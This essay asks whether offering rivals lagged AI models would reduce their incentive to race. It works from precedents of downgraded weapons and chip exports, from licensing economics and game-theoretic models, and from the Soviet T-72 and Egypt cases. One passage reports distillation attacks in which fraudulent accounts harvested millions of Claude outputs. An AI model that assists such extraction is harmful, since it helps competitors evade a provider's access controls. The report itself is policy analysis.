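# Downgraded arms and chip exports as a precedent for sharing older AI models with rivals

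## What are downgraded exports, and what would sharing an older AI model involve?

A downgraded export is a weaker or older version of a product, which a country or company sells abroad while keeping a better version for itself. Most known examples are weapons. The Soviet Union sold tanks and aircraft with simplified equipment, informally known as monkey models, and the United States decides country by country which of its jets, radars and missiles a foreign force may have. More recently, the practice has spread to the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). The American company Nvidia designed weaker chips, such as the H20, to comply with US export rules for China.

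Some people now propose doing the same with AI models. A country that leads in AI would offer its rivals a lagged model, one that is some months or one generation behind its best. They hope that a rival that already had a good model would feel less need to race to build its own. The worry is that the rival would take the model, keep racing and build its own sooner. Exports of downgraded weapons and chips provide decades of evidence on how buyers respond to such offers, although many of those buyers had a very different relationship with the seller than a rival in AI would.

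### Two kinds of downgrade

A cut-down version is a current product with some capability removed or limited for export. The Soviet MiG-23MS, a fighter sold to Middle Eastern customers in the 1970s, lacked the domestic model's infrared search sensor and could not fire missiles at targets beyond visual range. The Pentagon now plans such differences while a weapon is still in development. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Defense Exportability Program* (2017), a budget document, lists "capability differentials" and anti-tamper protection among the features that engineers should design in early. The systems in its plan for 2018 included a long-range radar, an air-to-ground missile and a machine for clearing land mines. According to the document, leaving the export variant until late raises costs, delays delivery and increases the risk of exposing sensitive technology.

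An older generation is a complete product that the seller has replaced with a better one. Nvidia's H200 chip is an example. The US government has allowed its sale to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators it was less advanced than Nvidia's Blackwell line, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*.

Weapons exports often lag without anyone intending to hold the buyer back. *Systems Acquisition and International Armaments Cooperation* (2024), a textbook chapter from the Defense Security Cooperation University, explains that the US government generally agrees to sell a major system only after it has finished operational testing and won approval for full production. A customer who wants the system sooner needs a waiver, and the offer must then note that the United States may never put the system into production.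 The rule exists because a foreign air force does not want to own a missile that nobody else maintains. The Pentagon also still supports many systems that its own forces have retired. So an ally's old American equipment is weak evidence of a deliberate downgrade.

Any rule that permits downgraded exports has to account for improving technology. A fixed ceiling keeps the permitted level constant, so the exports fall further behind each year. A sliding scale raises the permitted level as the seller or its rivals advance. An offer to share AI models "one generation behind" is a sliding scale, because each new generation raises the permitted level.

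### What sellers want and what buyers do

Revenue is the most obvious motive. The Department of Defense's *Defense Exportability Features*, a page on the same Pentagon programme, lists the programme's goals as earlier foreign sales, lower unit costs through longer production runs, forces that can operate together, and more competitive American products. Congress at first required manufacturers to pay at least half the cost of the design contracts, which makes sense only if they expect export orders. Sellers downgrade the product to protect secrets, leaving out the most sensitive parts because they fear capture, resale or copying. They also want influence, since a customer who needs spare parts or updates has a reason to stay on good terms.

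Two further aims matter more for AI, and people often conflate them. One is to keep the buyer dependent, and the other is to remove the buyer's reason to build its own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick voiced both in a television interview on 15 July 2025, after the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell to China again. He said the United States was offering roughly its "fourth best" chip and wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). Quartz quoted him as adding that China was "more than capable of building their own", and that the United States should therefore stay one step ahead of what China could make.

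A country can depend on foreign chips and still have reason to build its own. It may run most of its data centres on foreign chips and spend heavily on replacing them because of that dependence. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* makes roughly this objection to the 2025 policy, arguing that the aim of keeping China dependent on American technology does not fit with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

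A buyer can accept what the seller offers, bargain for something better, buy from someone else, build its own, or copy what it has bought. It can combine most of these, for example by accepting a shipment while funding a domestic competitor. The firms that would use a product may also want it when their government does not want them to buy it. Lutnick said that Chinese cloud companies wanted H200 chips, but that the central government had not let them buy, in order to keep investment focused on domestic industry.

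### What sharing a model would mean

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction, classification or the generation of text. Developers train a modern model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They run large numbers of examples through the program and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts act on one another. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, requires large data centres, scarce chips and expert staff, but anyone who has the finished weights can copy them with only storage and a connection.

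Most customers have API access to a model and never hold its weights. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. The customer sends a request over the internet to the provider's computers, which run the model and send back the answer.

Even so, answers alone are useful to a competitor. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that the first gains some of the second's abilities. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but competitors can also do it without permission. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).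 Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China at the time.

Generations are less clearly defined for AI models than for tanks. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the company's new frontier model. The previous Astra had come out only 75 days earlier, according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost in *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*. The new model was moderately more capable. OpenAI figures reported by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* show that it scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

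If every such release starts a new generation, a rival with the previous model would be less than three months behind. If only a change from GPT-6 to GPT-7 counts, the gap could be much longer, and the developer would decide when to change the number. An agreement could avoid this problem by stating the lag in months, though AI advances more in a month in some years than in others.

Both kinds of downgrade already exist among AI models on sale. GPT-6 Astra became an older generation in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is close to a cut-down version of Claude Mythos 5.2. The two are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Fable is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

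A lagged offer could take at least three forms:

- **API access.** The leader keeps the weights, can watch for misuse, can limit what the model answers, and can end the service whenever it likes. The recipient gets the use of the model without owning anything, and sends its questions through a competitor's computers. It can still attempt distillation.
- **A copy hosted in the recipient's country.** This keeps the recipient's data at home. How much else it changes depends on who controls the machines. If the leader's staff run sealed equipment, the arrangement resembles API access with a shorter cable. If the recipient runs the data centre, the leader has come close to handing over the weights, because someone with physical possession of the hardware has far more ways to extract them.
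- **The weights themselves.** The recipient can run the model without asking, modify it and train it further.

Handing over weights is also irreversible. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes public releases of weights as "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close one that it has opened. A private transfer to a single government cannot be undone for that government either. Handing over weights also makes a cut-down version harder to sustain, because people who hold the weights can tamper with a model after its release, a difficulty that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses at length. A limit that works on the provider's computers may therefore not survive on the recipient's. An older model would remain behind newer ones unless the recipient improved it.

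In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis list several strategic motives a leader in AI might have for sharing: to strengthen partnerships and counter an adversary's influence, to make access conditional on common safety standards, and to calm a race by making it seem less bad to lose. Only the last motive bears directly on whether a rival keeps building.

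The shared model also has to be better than what the rival can get for free. Anyone can download open-weight models, and the best of them trail the closed frontier by only several months, according to the Singapore Consensus. A nine-month-old model from the leader might therefore be no better than one the rival could already download. Clare and colleagues raise the same difficulty about sharing in general, arguing that it may prove redundant if AI spreads through markets anyway. They note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times.

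### How to tell whether a buyer is satisfied

Sales figures can't show whether a downgraded export satisfied the buyer or sped it up, because a country can import a technology while developing its own. The evidence has to come from the buyer's indigenous programme, its own effort to develop the technology it would otherwise import. The buyer was satisfied if it cut, delayed or dropped that programme. The import sped the buyer up if there is evidence that it shortened the programme, for instance by giving engineers a design to copy or a part they could not yet make. In a third outcome, the buyer accepts the import but continues its programme at the same pace. A buyer that refuses the product and develops its own has not been satisfied either, but the product cannot have sped it up.

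It is hard to demonstrate how much a buyer learned from an import. A domestic product that looks like an earlier import may copy much of it or only its general design, and the buyer seldom says which. The gains from distillation are also hard to measure. The 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported show that the three laboratories wanted Claude's outputs, but the number alone is little evidence of how many months they saved.

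Whether a downgraded export helps a rival also depends on which of the rival's programmes is meant. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) objected in a letter of 18 July that the H20 was far better than anything China could make itself and would substantially advance Chinese AI. Lutnick defended the sales as a way to keep China buying American chips. Both could be right, since the same shipment might slow Chinese chipmaking and speed up the training of Chinese models. For a lagged model, the relevant programme is the rival's effort to train its own frontier models. A rival that uses the imported model to write software or run hospitals gains something, perhaps a lot, but those uses do not shorten that effort.

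The House Select Committee on the CCP argued that an export should be compared with what the buyer can obtain at home in quantity, not with the seller's best product. In a letter of 25 August, the committee (2025) proposed a rule based on this principle, under which the US would sell China chips at most marginally better than China's own best and cap China's total computing power at a tenth of America's. The aim was to prolong China's dependence while holding back its most advanced AI.

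How a buyer responds depends heavily on whether it is a client, which depends on the seller and does not threaten it, or a rival, which competes with the seller and could overtake it. Most of the Pentagon's arrangements for export variants are meant for clients. Their purpose under the statute, in GovInfo's *Technology protection features activities*, is to raise the military capability of allies and partners or help coalition forces work together. In these cases the seller wants the buyer to be strong, but not quite as well equipped as itself. Many clients also never had the money or industry to develop their own jets, so selling them older ones displaces no domestic programme and is not evidence that older jets keep countries from building their own.

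Clients and rivals also differ in cut-off risk, the buyer's estimate of the chance that the seller will later stop supply. According to DSCU, American policy is to take reasonable steps to support the systems the United States has sold for as long as the customer chooses to operate them. A client that believes this can reasonably skip the expense of an alternative. A rival has much less reason to believe it, because the seller's incentive to stop supply grows as the rival catches up. A provider can also switch off API access far faster than an air force runs out of spare parts. Clare and colleagues note that dependence worries recipients but may look like an advantage to the states that supply them. This gives a rival a reason to keep its own programme going even while it uses the import.

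The labels "client" and "rival" describe a relationship only at a given time. A client that quarrels with its supplier can become a rival within a few years, with the supplier's older equipment already in its factories.

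## When does selling an older version weaken a rival's reason to build its own?

Companies face a similar choice to governments when a competitor could invent a replacement for their product. They can keep their technology to themselves or license it to the competitor for a fee. In *Deterrence by market sharing*, Gallini (1984) argued that a dominant firm can have a strategic reason to license, because giving a possible competitor a share of the market leaves that competitor with less to gain from research.

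A firm that already earns money from a licence gains less from a successful invention than a firm with no product, because the new profit replaces its income from the licence. The research costs the same either way, so the licensed firm may decide not to do it.

### The licence as a stepping stone

In *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing*, Choi (1997) pointed out that Gallini's result depends on an assumption common in economics at the time, that a firm's current technology does not affect its ability to invent the next one. Under that assumption, a licence reduces a competitor's motive for research without changing its skill. Choi argued that innovation is usually cumulative, so a licence can help the competitor overtake the firm that granted it. He called this the "boomerang" effect.

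In Choi's model, the seller can license either a core technology or a peripheral one. The core technology is cheaper to produce with and lets the buyer compete to develop the next generation of the product. Whoever develops it first takes the whole market. If the seller innovates three times as fast as the buyer, the buyer has a one in four chance of winning, so a seller that licenses the core technology loses a quarter of the next generation's value on average. Licensing only the peripheral technology avoids this loss, because the buyer cannot develop the next generation with it.

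This gives a seller a reason to offer less than its best. Choi cites research on British companies in India that found firms with radically new products preferred to license earlier generations. In *The quality of licensed technology*, Rockett (1990) let the seller choose the technology's age, and showed that a seller may use age and royalties together to raise its profits and discourage imitation.

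An older technology may still contain most of what an engineer needs to know to build its successor, though. How much an older export helps the buyer's research therefore depends on what the buyer can learn from it, and its age is only a rough guide to that.

Choi also argued that the danger of being overtaken leads firms to hold back their best technology only because their contracts are incomplete. If the two firms could write a complete contract, the seller would license its best technology and charge enough to cover the risk. But no contract can describe know-how precisely enough for a court to check what the seller delivered. Firms partly address this with royalties, which give the seller a stake in the buyer's success, and with grant-back clauses, which require the buyer to share its improvements. In a survey Choi cites, 43 percent of licensing agreements had a grant-back clause. Rival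 states have no court that could enforce such a clause, and it is hard to set a price that would compensate a government for losing a military lead.

The effect also depends on how far apart the two firms are. *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation* (Gallini and Winter, 1985) studies a market with two firms and finds that the option to license discourages research when one firm's production costs start far below the other's, but encourages it when their costs are close. This suggests that offering an older version is most likely to weaken a rival's reason to build its own when the rival is already far behind.

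### Why sellers damage their own products

Sellers also weaken products for reasons unrelated to the buyer's research. In 1990, IBM introduced a cheaper laser printer that was 50 percent slower than the original. A computer magazine found that the two machines were identical except for chips IBM had added to slow the cheaper one, according to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017). Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996) explains this practice as price discrimination, in which a seller charges more to customers who are willing to pay more.

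Suppose a company makes printers at almost no cost and has two customers. An office would pay 100 for a fast printer and 50 for a slow one, while a household would pay 40 and 35. If the company sells only fast printers, it earns the most by charging 100 and selling only to the office. If it also offers a slow printer at 35, it has to cut the price of the fast one to 85, or the office will switch to the slow one. It then earns 120. The office pays less than before and the household gets a printer, which illustrates Deneckere and McAfee's point that damaging a product can leave everyone better off.

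Selling a downgraded version doesn't always raise profits. If a slow printer were worth half as much as a fast one to both customers, the company could charge only 20 and 70, and would earn 90 instead of 100. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, proved that damaging a product never pays when every customer loses the same proportion of its value and the damaged version costs as much to make. He showed that the ideal downgrade keeps basic functions for customers who value the product least and removes what matters to those who value it most. A government choosing what to export might look for something similar, such as an AI model that works well for running an office but is little use for developing better models.

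The theory of damaged goods leaves out most of what matters between rival states. McAfee's customers can buy either version of a printer or neither, but they can't start making their own. They also don't compete with the seller, so the seller loses nothing when they put the product to good use. And they can always get the fast printer if they pay enough, whereas a government that limits exports may refuse to sell its best technology at any price.

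Buyers may also be able to reverse a downgrade. McAfee describes a DVD player that could play European discs using a button Sharp had hidden under the remote control's plastic cover. Enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover to reach it. Sharp risked only a little revenue, but a state whose downgrade was reversed could lose the advantage it had tried to protect. So the theory explains why selling a weaker version can be profitable, but it gives no reason to expect that a rival will stop building its own.

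### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022) model a race between rival states in *The IAEA Solution*, a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In their model, the leader can share technology if the laggard stops doing research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they compare the bargain to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

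The model has two states, each with a stock of AI knowledge, and one starts ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Any new discovery by the leading state may be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, but neither state knows how many discoveries away it is. At the end of each period, the leading state chooses how much of its extra knowledge to share.

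Knowledge is also valuable before the breakthrough. The leader keeps the full benefit of anything only it knows, but the two states split the benefit of anything they both know, so the leader loses half of a discovery's value by sharing it. In every period after the breakthrough, the state that reached it first receives a prize and the other suffers a loss.

If neither state responds to what the other has done, they usually race, although a laggard may give up if it falls far enough behind. If they do respond to each other, they can cooperate instead. The laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them stays the same, so the discoveries the leader shares become more advanced as its own research does, though it keeps the final breakthrough to itself. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, the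 deal ends permanently.

The leader gains a guaranteed victory and avoids the accidents that the laggard would have caused. The laggard gets steadily better technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. Whether these gains persuade both sides depends on the size of the gap between them. The laggard may prefer to race if it is close behind, because it has a good chance of winning, and the leader may prefer not to share if it is far ahead, because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this need for a medium-sized gap the "Goldilocks effect".

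In one of their calculations, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard races, and with a gap of three or more, the leader stops sharing. When they reduce only the penalty for losing, from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every gap. The laggard would now accept it at any gap, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier to reach.

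The everyday value of AI also affects whether sharing works. If each discovery is valuable enough in its own right, both states have too much to gain from breaking the deal, and no gap will prevent a race. If each discovery is worth little, a distant laggard gives up even when the leader shares nothing. Sharing an older model with that laggard would appear to work, although the laggard would have stopped anyway.

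Stafford and Trager also consider whether the leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. They find that payments can work, but under some conditions fail where sharing technology succeeds. As the gap grows, the laggard's threat to race weakens, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the agreement.

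In a footnote, Stafford and Trager mention API access as another way to compensate a laggard, but they don't model it. It seems closer to a payment than to shared knowledge. If the laggard learns little from using the service, it will fall further behind in its ability to build its own model and become less able to punish the leader for ending access. That makes the leader's promise to continue access less believable, even though teaching the laggard little is what makes the arrangement safe for the leader.

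In the model, the deal can hold without perfect monitoring. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving technology, and the deal can survive if the breakthrough is far enough away, or if accidents are likely or damaging. Accidents also expose the secret research, which fits AI less well because a state could train an AI model in secret without any visible accident. In another extension, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery on a fixed schedule instead. A similar arrangement might suit AI developers, who often have better models than those they have released.

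All of this depends on the laggard's promise to stop. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which a developer can reward a competitor for working safely, for instance with knowledge or staff. The reward makes the competitor faster, because it is still racing. Stafford and Trager's results support trading technology for restraint, but they give much weaker support for selling a rival an older model and hoping that it loses interest.

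### A rival decides whether to build

In the simpler case, without any promise, suppose that having its own model is worth 80 to a rival, building it costs 40, and having no model is worth 20. The leader then offers the rival an older model, worth 60 to the rival, for free.

Without the offer, the rival builds its own model, because building leaves it with 40 (80 minus the cost of 40) and doing nothing leaves it with only 20. With the offer, it stops building, because buying the older version leaves it with 60. It gives up a better model because the improvement is not worth the cost of building.

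Now suppose the leader may later cut off supply, with probability *p*, leaving the rival with no model. Accepting the offer and stopping is then worth 60 − 40*p* on average, which is better than building only when *p* is below one half.

Learning from the import can lead the rival to build instead of stopping, even if supply is perfectly safe. If studying the older model lowers the cost of building from 40 to 15, building is worth 65, more than the 60 from stopping. A greater risk of being cut off would strengthen the case for building. The rival also builds if the older model is worth too little to it, say 30, just as it would have without the offer.

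| Situation | Value of stopping | Value of building | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 20 | 40 | Build |
| Older model worth 60, supply certain | 60 | 40 | Stop |
| Same model, 25% chance of a cut-off | 50 | 40 | Stop |
| Same model, 75% chance of a cut-off | 30 | 40 | Build |
| Same model, supply certain, learning cuts the building cost to 15 | 60 | 65 | Build |
| Older model worth 30, supply certain | 30 | 40 | Build |

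Cut-off risk and learning from the import reinforce each other in giving the rival a reason to build. If supply is certain, the import has to cut the cost of building by more than half, to below 20, before the rival will build. With a 25 percent chance of a cut-off, a cost just below 30 is enough. A leader that often threatens to stop supply therefore can't let its rival learn as much without prompting it to build.

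The leader also can't solve the problem just by making a more generous offer. A better model gives the rival more reason to stop building its own, but it may also teach the rival more. Suppose a model worth 60 lowers the rival's cost of building to 15, while a weaker one worth 45 lowers it only to 37. With the better model, the rival would still build, because it would gain 65 after costs, more than the 60 it gets from using the model it was given. With the weaker one, it would stop, because building would gain it only 43, less than 45. Whether a real technology has a middle range of quality that deters building depends on how quickly learning increases with quality.

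The effect also depends on the buyer. In Choi's model, the buyer's chance of overtaking the seller depends on its ability to absorb the technology. Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2014), in *Technology licensing and innovation performance*, treat the age of a licensed technology and the number of licences as separate influences on innovation by Chinese high-tech firms that entered their industries late. A rival with thousands of experienced engineers could learn far more from the same import than a country with none, so the same offer might satisfy one buyer but speed up another's work on its own version.

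### What the example leaves out

In the example, the rival must choose between the older model and its own, but in practice it could use the older model while it builds. If that temporary use is worth more than 20, building becomes worth more than 60 and the rival keeps building, even if supply is certain and there is nothing to learn. The leader could threaten to withdraw the model if the rival keeps building, which is how Stafford and Trager's bargain works. But the leader would then need a way to detect the building, and the rival would have a new reason to worry about being cut off.

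The example also ignores the value of rank. A government may want to lead in AI for prestige or for the military power it expects from leading, and an older model can't satisfy that wish because the leader always keeps something better. If a chance at first place adds 25 to the value of building, building comes out ahead, 65 to 60, and the rival builds. This matters most when small leads decide who wins, because a model six months behind may be nearly worthless for winning such a race even if it is nearly as useful as the best one for running a tax office. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that such races are usually more dangerous.

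The example also simplifies by assuming that a rival that has stopped can't start again, which may make stopping look riskier than it is. If the rival could restart immediately at the original cost of 40, a cut-off would leave it with 40 rather than 20. Stopping would then never be worth less than building, however likely the cut-off. Cut-off risk matters because programmes are hard to restart once engineers have left and factories have closed. A rival could keep a small programme going as insurance, which might cost much less than a full race.

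Finally, the example treats the rival as a single decision-maker, although its companies and its government may want different things. The leader and the rival may also disagree about *p*. Even if the leader intends to keep supplying, the rival may expect to be cut off in the first serious crisis.

### What the historical cases can test

If selling rivals older versions weakens their reason to build their own, we would expect some buyers that could have built their own weapons or chips to have cut or cancelled programmes after a good enough offer. The effect should be weaker when the import is much worse than what the buyer could make.

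If the risk of being cut off matters to buyers, they should spend more on their own programmes after an embargo, or even after a credible threat of one. The higher spending should last for some time after sales resume, because a seller that has stopped supply once could do so again.

If a buyer learned from an import, the details of its later products should show it. Buyers that received factories, blueprints or equipment they could take apart should also have developed successors sooner than similar buyers that received little beyond finished goods. An older export that came with a production line may therefore have helped a buyer more than a newer one that the seller kept sealed and serviced itself.

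If rank instead explains buyers' decisions, those that wanted to overtake the seller should have kept building even when the import was good, the supply looked safe and their own version was more expensive, while clients content to stay behind should have been easier to satisfy with imports.

In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader has more reason to share when the laggard poses a real threat to catch up. This implies that sellers of arms and chips would have improved their offers as buyers came closer to making their own. If they did, a buyer could have kept its programme going partly to get a better import, and the programme might have been worth funding even if it never produced a competitive weapon or chip.

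## What did the Soviet Union gain and lose by exporting older and weaker weapons?

The Soviet Union armed dozens of countries, most of them clients with little arms industry. Their complaints show how buyers felt about receiving inferior weapons, but China is a better test of whether such imports keep a country from developing its own weapons. China received an obsolete Soviet missile in 1957, fell out with Moscow within three years, and had its own nuclear missile by 1966.

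### Where "monkey model" comes from

The term "monkey model" reached Western readers through Viktor Suvorov, the pen name of Vladimir Rezun, a Soviet military intelligence officer who defected to Britain in 1978. In *Inside the Soviet Army* (1982), Suvorov wrote that Soviet designers prepared a full version of a weapon, which the army received in peacetime, and a simplified version, the monkey model, which factories could produce in huge numbers during a major war. Moscow also exported monkey models, with the further benefit that Western armies that captured or bought one would underestimate the original. Suvorov wrote that he had compared a BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicle made for the Soviet army with one made for Arab buyers and had counted 63 simplifications in the export version.

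These purposes are partly compatible. A simple weapon is cheap, conscripts can learn it quickly, and it reveals little if an enemy captures it. But the deception works only if foreigners mistake the export version for the one the Soviet military uses, and then they will also blame Soviet engineering when a client loses a battle.

Suvorov is an unreliable witness on details. *Ghosts of the East*, an article on Soviet vehicles that never existed, recounts that he also told the West about a fictitious tank destroyer called the IT-130. It says he may have been spreading disinformation or trying to please the people questioning him. There is good evidence from other sources that Moscow built separate export versions, so the general claim stands. How much weaker they were has to be settled weapon by weapon, and specialists have argued most over the T-72 tank.

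### How much weaker was the exported T-72?

The T-72 was cheaper and less advanced than the T-64, which the Soviet army also used. Moscow had not exported the T-64 even to its Warsaw Pact allies, according to *Soviet Tank Programs* (1984), a declassified CIA memorandum. Choosing to export the T-72 instead was therefore a bigger downgrade than removing parts from it.

Within the T-72 family, the domestic model to compare is the T-72A of 1979. Its turret had a layer of other material inside the steel. Such armour is particularly good at stopping shaped charges, the warheads on most anti-tank missiles, which pierce armour with a jet of metal. Moscow sold two main export counterparts:

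| | T-72A (Soviet army) | T-72M (export) | T-72M1 (export) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 1979 | Abroad by 1983 | 1982 in the Soviet Union, 1986 in Poland and Czechoslovakia |
| Front of turret | Layered | Solid cast steel | Layered, as on the T-72A |
| Rangefinder | Laser | Laser | Laser |
| Ammunition | Current Soviet rounds | Usually older rounds | Usually older rounds |

The CIA estimated the difference in armour, expressing protection as the thickness of steel that would stop the same weapon. It put the turret of the T-72M at 450 millimetres against both shaped charges and solid metal darts fired from a gun. It put the turret of a newer tank, seen in the Moscow parade of November 1981 and whose description fits the T-72A, at 500 millimetres against darts and 650 against shaped charges. It estimated the front of the hull at 350 millimetres against darts on the T-72M and 400 to 450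 on the newer tank. By these estimates, the newer tank was modestly better protected against another tank's gun and much better protected against a missile.

Those are estimates, and the analysts admitted that they had reliable details of the frontal armour of only one modern Soviet tank, the basic T-72. They also used "T-72M" for tanks in Soviet service as well as for exports. This makes the comparison less clear, but the Soviet army did itself use a lot of older equipment. By the CIA's count, Soviet ground forces had 5,633 T-72 and T-72M tanks and only 1,658 of the newer kind. A Syrian or Indian crew in a T-72M therefore had roughly the same tank as most Soviet T-72 crews. In the Soviet Far East, opposite China, fewer than one tank in twenty was designed after 1961.

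Enthusiasts who have compared the models tend to think the downgrade has been exaggerated. The blog Below the Turret Ring argues that export T-72s differed from Soviet ones mainly in when they came out. It describes the T-72M1 as essentially a T-72A released three years later, and says only the T-72M, which mixed old and new features, can fairly be called a monkey model. *T-72M*, a reference page on the export tanks, emphasizes their simpler armour, sights and ammunition, and says they were often a generation behind. But it also concludes that all but the earliest did not perform very differently from Soviet tanks. Tests also cast doubt on the claim that export tanks used poor steel. The Soviet Armour Blog (2017) describes trials in Germany in which the turret of a former East German T-72M1 took 24 hits without cracking, although some of the shots may have penetrated it.

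Soviet tank exports involved both delay and deliberate weakening, in different models. Moscow could have fitted the T-72M with the better turret but chose not to. The T-72M1 was closer to an older generation, and how old depended on where it was made. A Soviet-made one trailed the T-72A by three years. When Polish and Czechoslovak factories began making it in 1986, the gap was seven years and the Soviet army had already moved on to the better-protected T-72B.

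Ammunition is easy to overlook in these comparisons because it does not show in a photograph of the tank. The Iraqi army fought the 1991 Gulf War with rounds a generation behind those of the Soviet army. A seller can downgrade a tank by supplying older rounds, without changing the tank itself, and the buyer may not discover this until it fights. The seller can also reverse the downgrade with one shipment of newer rounds.

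### Allies and Arab buyers

Moscow treated its Warsaw Pact allies only slightly better than its Arab customers. Below the Turret Ring lists separate versions of the T-72M and T-72M1 for the two groups, with the same armour, gun, engine and fire control. They differed only in protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Model Military International, a modelling magazine, also reports that the allies got reduced protection of this kind and everyone else got almost none. It says the first export tanks had a single plate at the front of the hull instead of the Soviet three-layer armour, but the CIA did not find this. The CIA did find that the radiation lining in the exported T-72 looked weaker than the lining in the much older T-55s that Poland built.

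The pattern makes sense as military planning. Polish and East German troops would have fought beside the Soviet army in a European war that might turn nuclear, so Moscow had a direct interest in their survival. It had no comparable reason to pay for radiation shielding in Libya.

By 1984 India, Iraq, Syria and Libya had all bought more T-72 tanks than the Soviet allies Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria had. Poland had one battalion of T-72s among about 3,400 medium tanks, more than a fifth of which were T-34s, a Second World War design. Hungary and Bulgaria had a few dozen T-72s each. The allies were supposed to supply themselves from licensed production in Poland and Czechoslovakia, but the Czechoslovak plant was missing its target of about 300 tanks a year because it could not get enough of the key components. Moscow had been pressing these governments to modernise, and the CIA described their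 response as one of "varying degrees of enthusiasm". An ally's slowness to buy the T-72 therefore does not necessarily show that Soviet secrecy held it back.

Some recipients went beyond assembly and developed their own versions of Soviet tanks. Romania based a tank on the older T-55 and, according to the CIA, reportedly sold 200 of them to Egypt. Yugoslavia obtained a licence for the T-72, added its own fire-control system, and sold the resulting M-84 to Kuwait, whose crews used it against Iraq in 1991. Yugoslavia had partly undone the downgrade and then competed with the Soviet Union for an Arab customer. This is a small example of the boomerang effect in Choi's model of licensing, and it happened in a country with both a licence and an electronics industry.

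### Did secrecy pay?

Holding back its best tanks seems to have helped the Soviet Union keep their armour secret. A 1984 CIA memorandum shows that the agency felt it understood the armour of only one modern Soviet tank, the basic T-72, which Moscow had exported. Its analysts knew much less about the T-64 and T-80, which Moscow had kept at home. The memorandum does not explain why they understood the T-72 better, but the likely reason is access to tanks in foreign hands.

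The weaker exports were less successful at misleading rivals about Soviet tanks. The same analysts saw no outward difference between Soviet and exported T-72s, but they still allowed that the Soviet ones might be better and did not take the exported tank as the limit of what Soviet factories could do. NATO armies also prepared for the T-72 as a serious threat. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the United States hurried to replace its older M1 tanks with the better-armed M1A1, and Britain bolted extra armour to its Challengers.

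Iraq's T-72s then lost badly, and Soviet weapons lost prestige with them. The export armour and old ammunition gave defenders of Soviet weapons only a partial excuse. The Americans' greatest technical advantage was a thermal sight, which let their gunners see through darkness and smoke and fire first. The Soviet army's own T-72s used the same older infrared equipment as Iraq's, so a battalion of T-72As would have had much the same trouble seeing. Iraqi crews were also poorly trained and often sat in fixed positions under air attack. The downgrade quite possibly changed how many shots it took to destroy an Iraqi tank but had little effect on who won.

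### Egypt wanted aircraft that could reach Israel

Egypt's quarrel with Moscow is the best-known case of a client rebelling over the weapons it received. After Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force in 1967, the Soviet Union replaced the losses within months, largely with more MiGs. In 1969 the United States began delivering F-4 Phantoms to Israel, and Israeli pilots soon bombed targets deep inside Egypt. The MiG-21, a short-range interceptor, could not do the same to Israel. President Nasser, and after 1970 his successor Anwar Sadat, asked for aircraft that could, but Moscow put them off.

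In 1971 the Soviet Union did send Egypt an advanced aircraft, the MiG-25, one of the fastest in the world, but Soviet crews flew it under Soviet command. In his memoir *In Search of Identity* (1978), Sadat recalled that Soviet leaders had offered him missile-carrying aircraft on condition that he use them only with Moscow's permission, and that he had angrily refused. Late deliveries made matters worse, because he had publicly promised that 1971 would be the year of decision in the conflict with Israel. In May 1972, Leonid Brezhnev and Richard Nixon jointly called for military relaxation in the Middle East. Sadat took this as a sign that Moscow cared more about its relations with Washington than about helping him recover the Sinai.

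Sadat expelled the Soviet advisers in July 1972, along with the Soviet units that manned part of Egypt's air defences. Moscow responded by sending more weapons, including Scud missiles that could reach Israeli territory. The following April, Sadat told *Newsweek* that he was satisfied with what the Soviet Union was supplying, and six months later he went to war with Israel.

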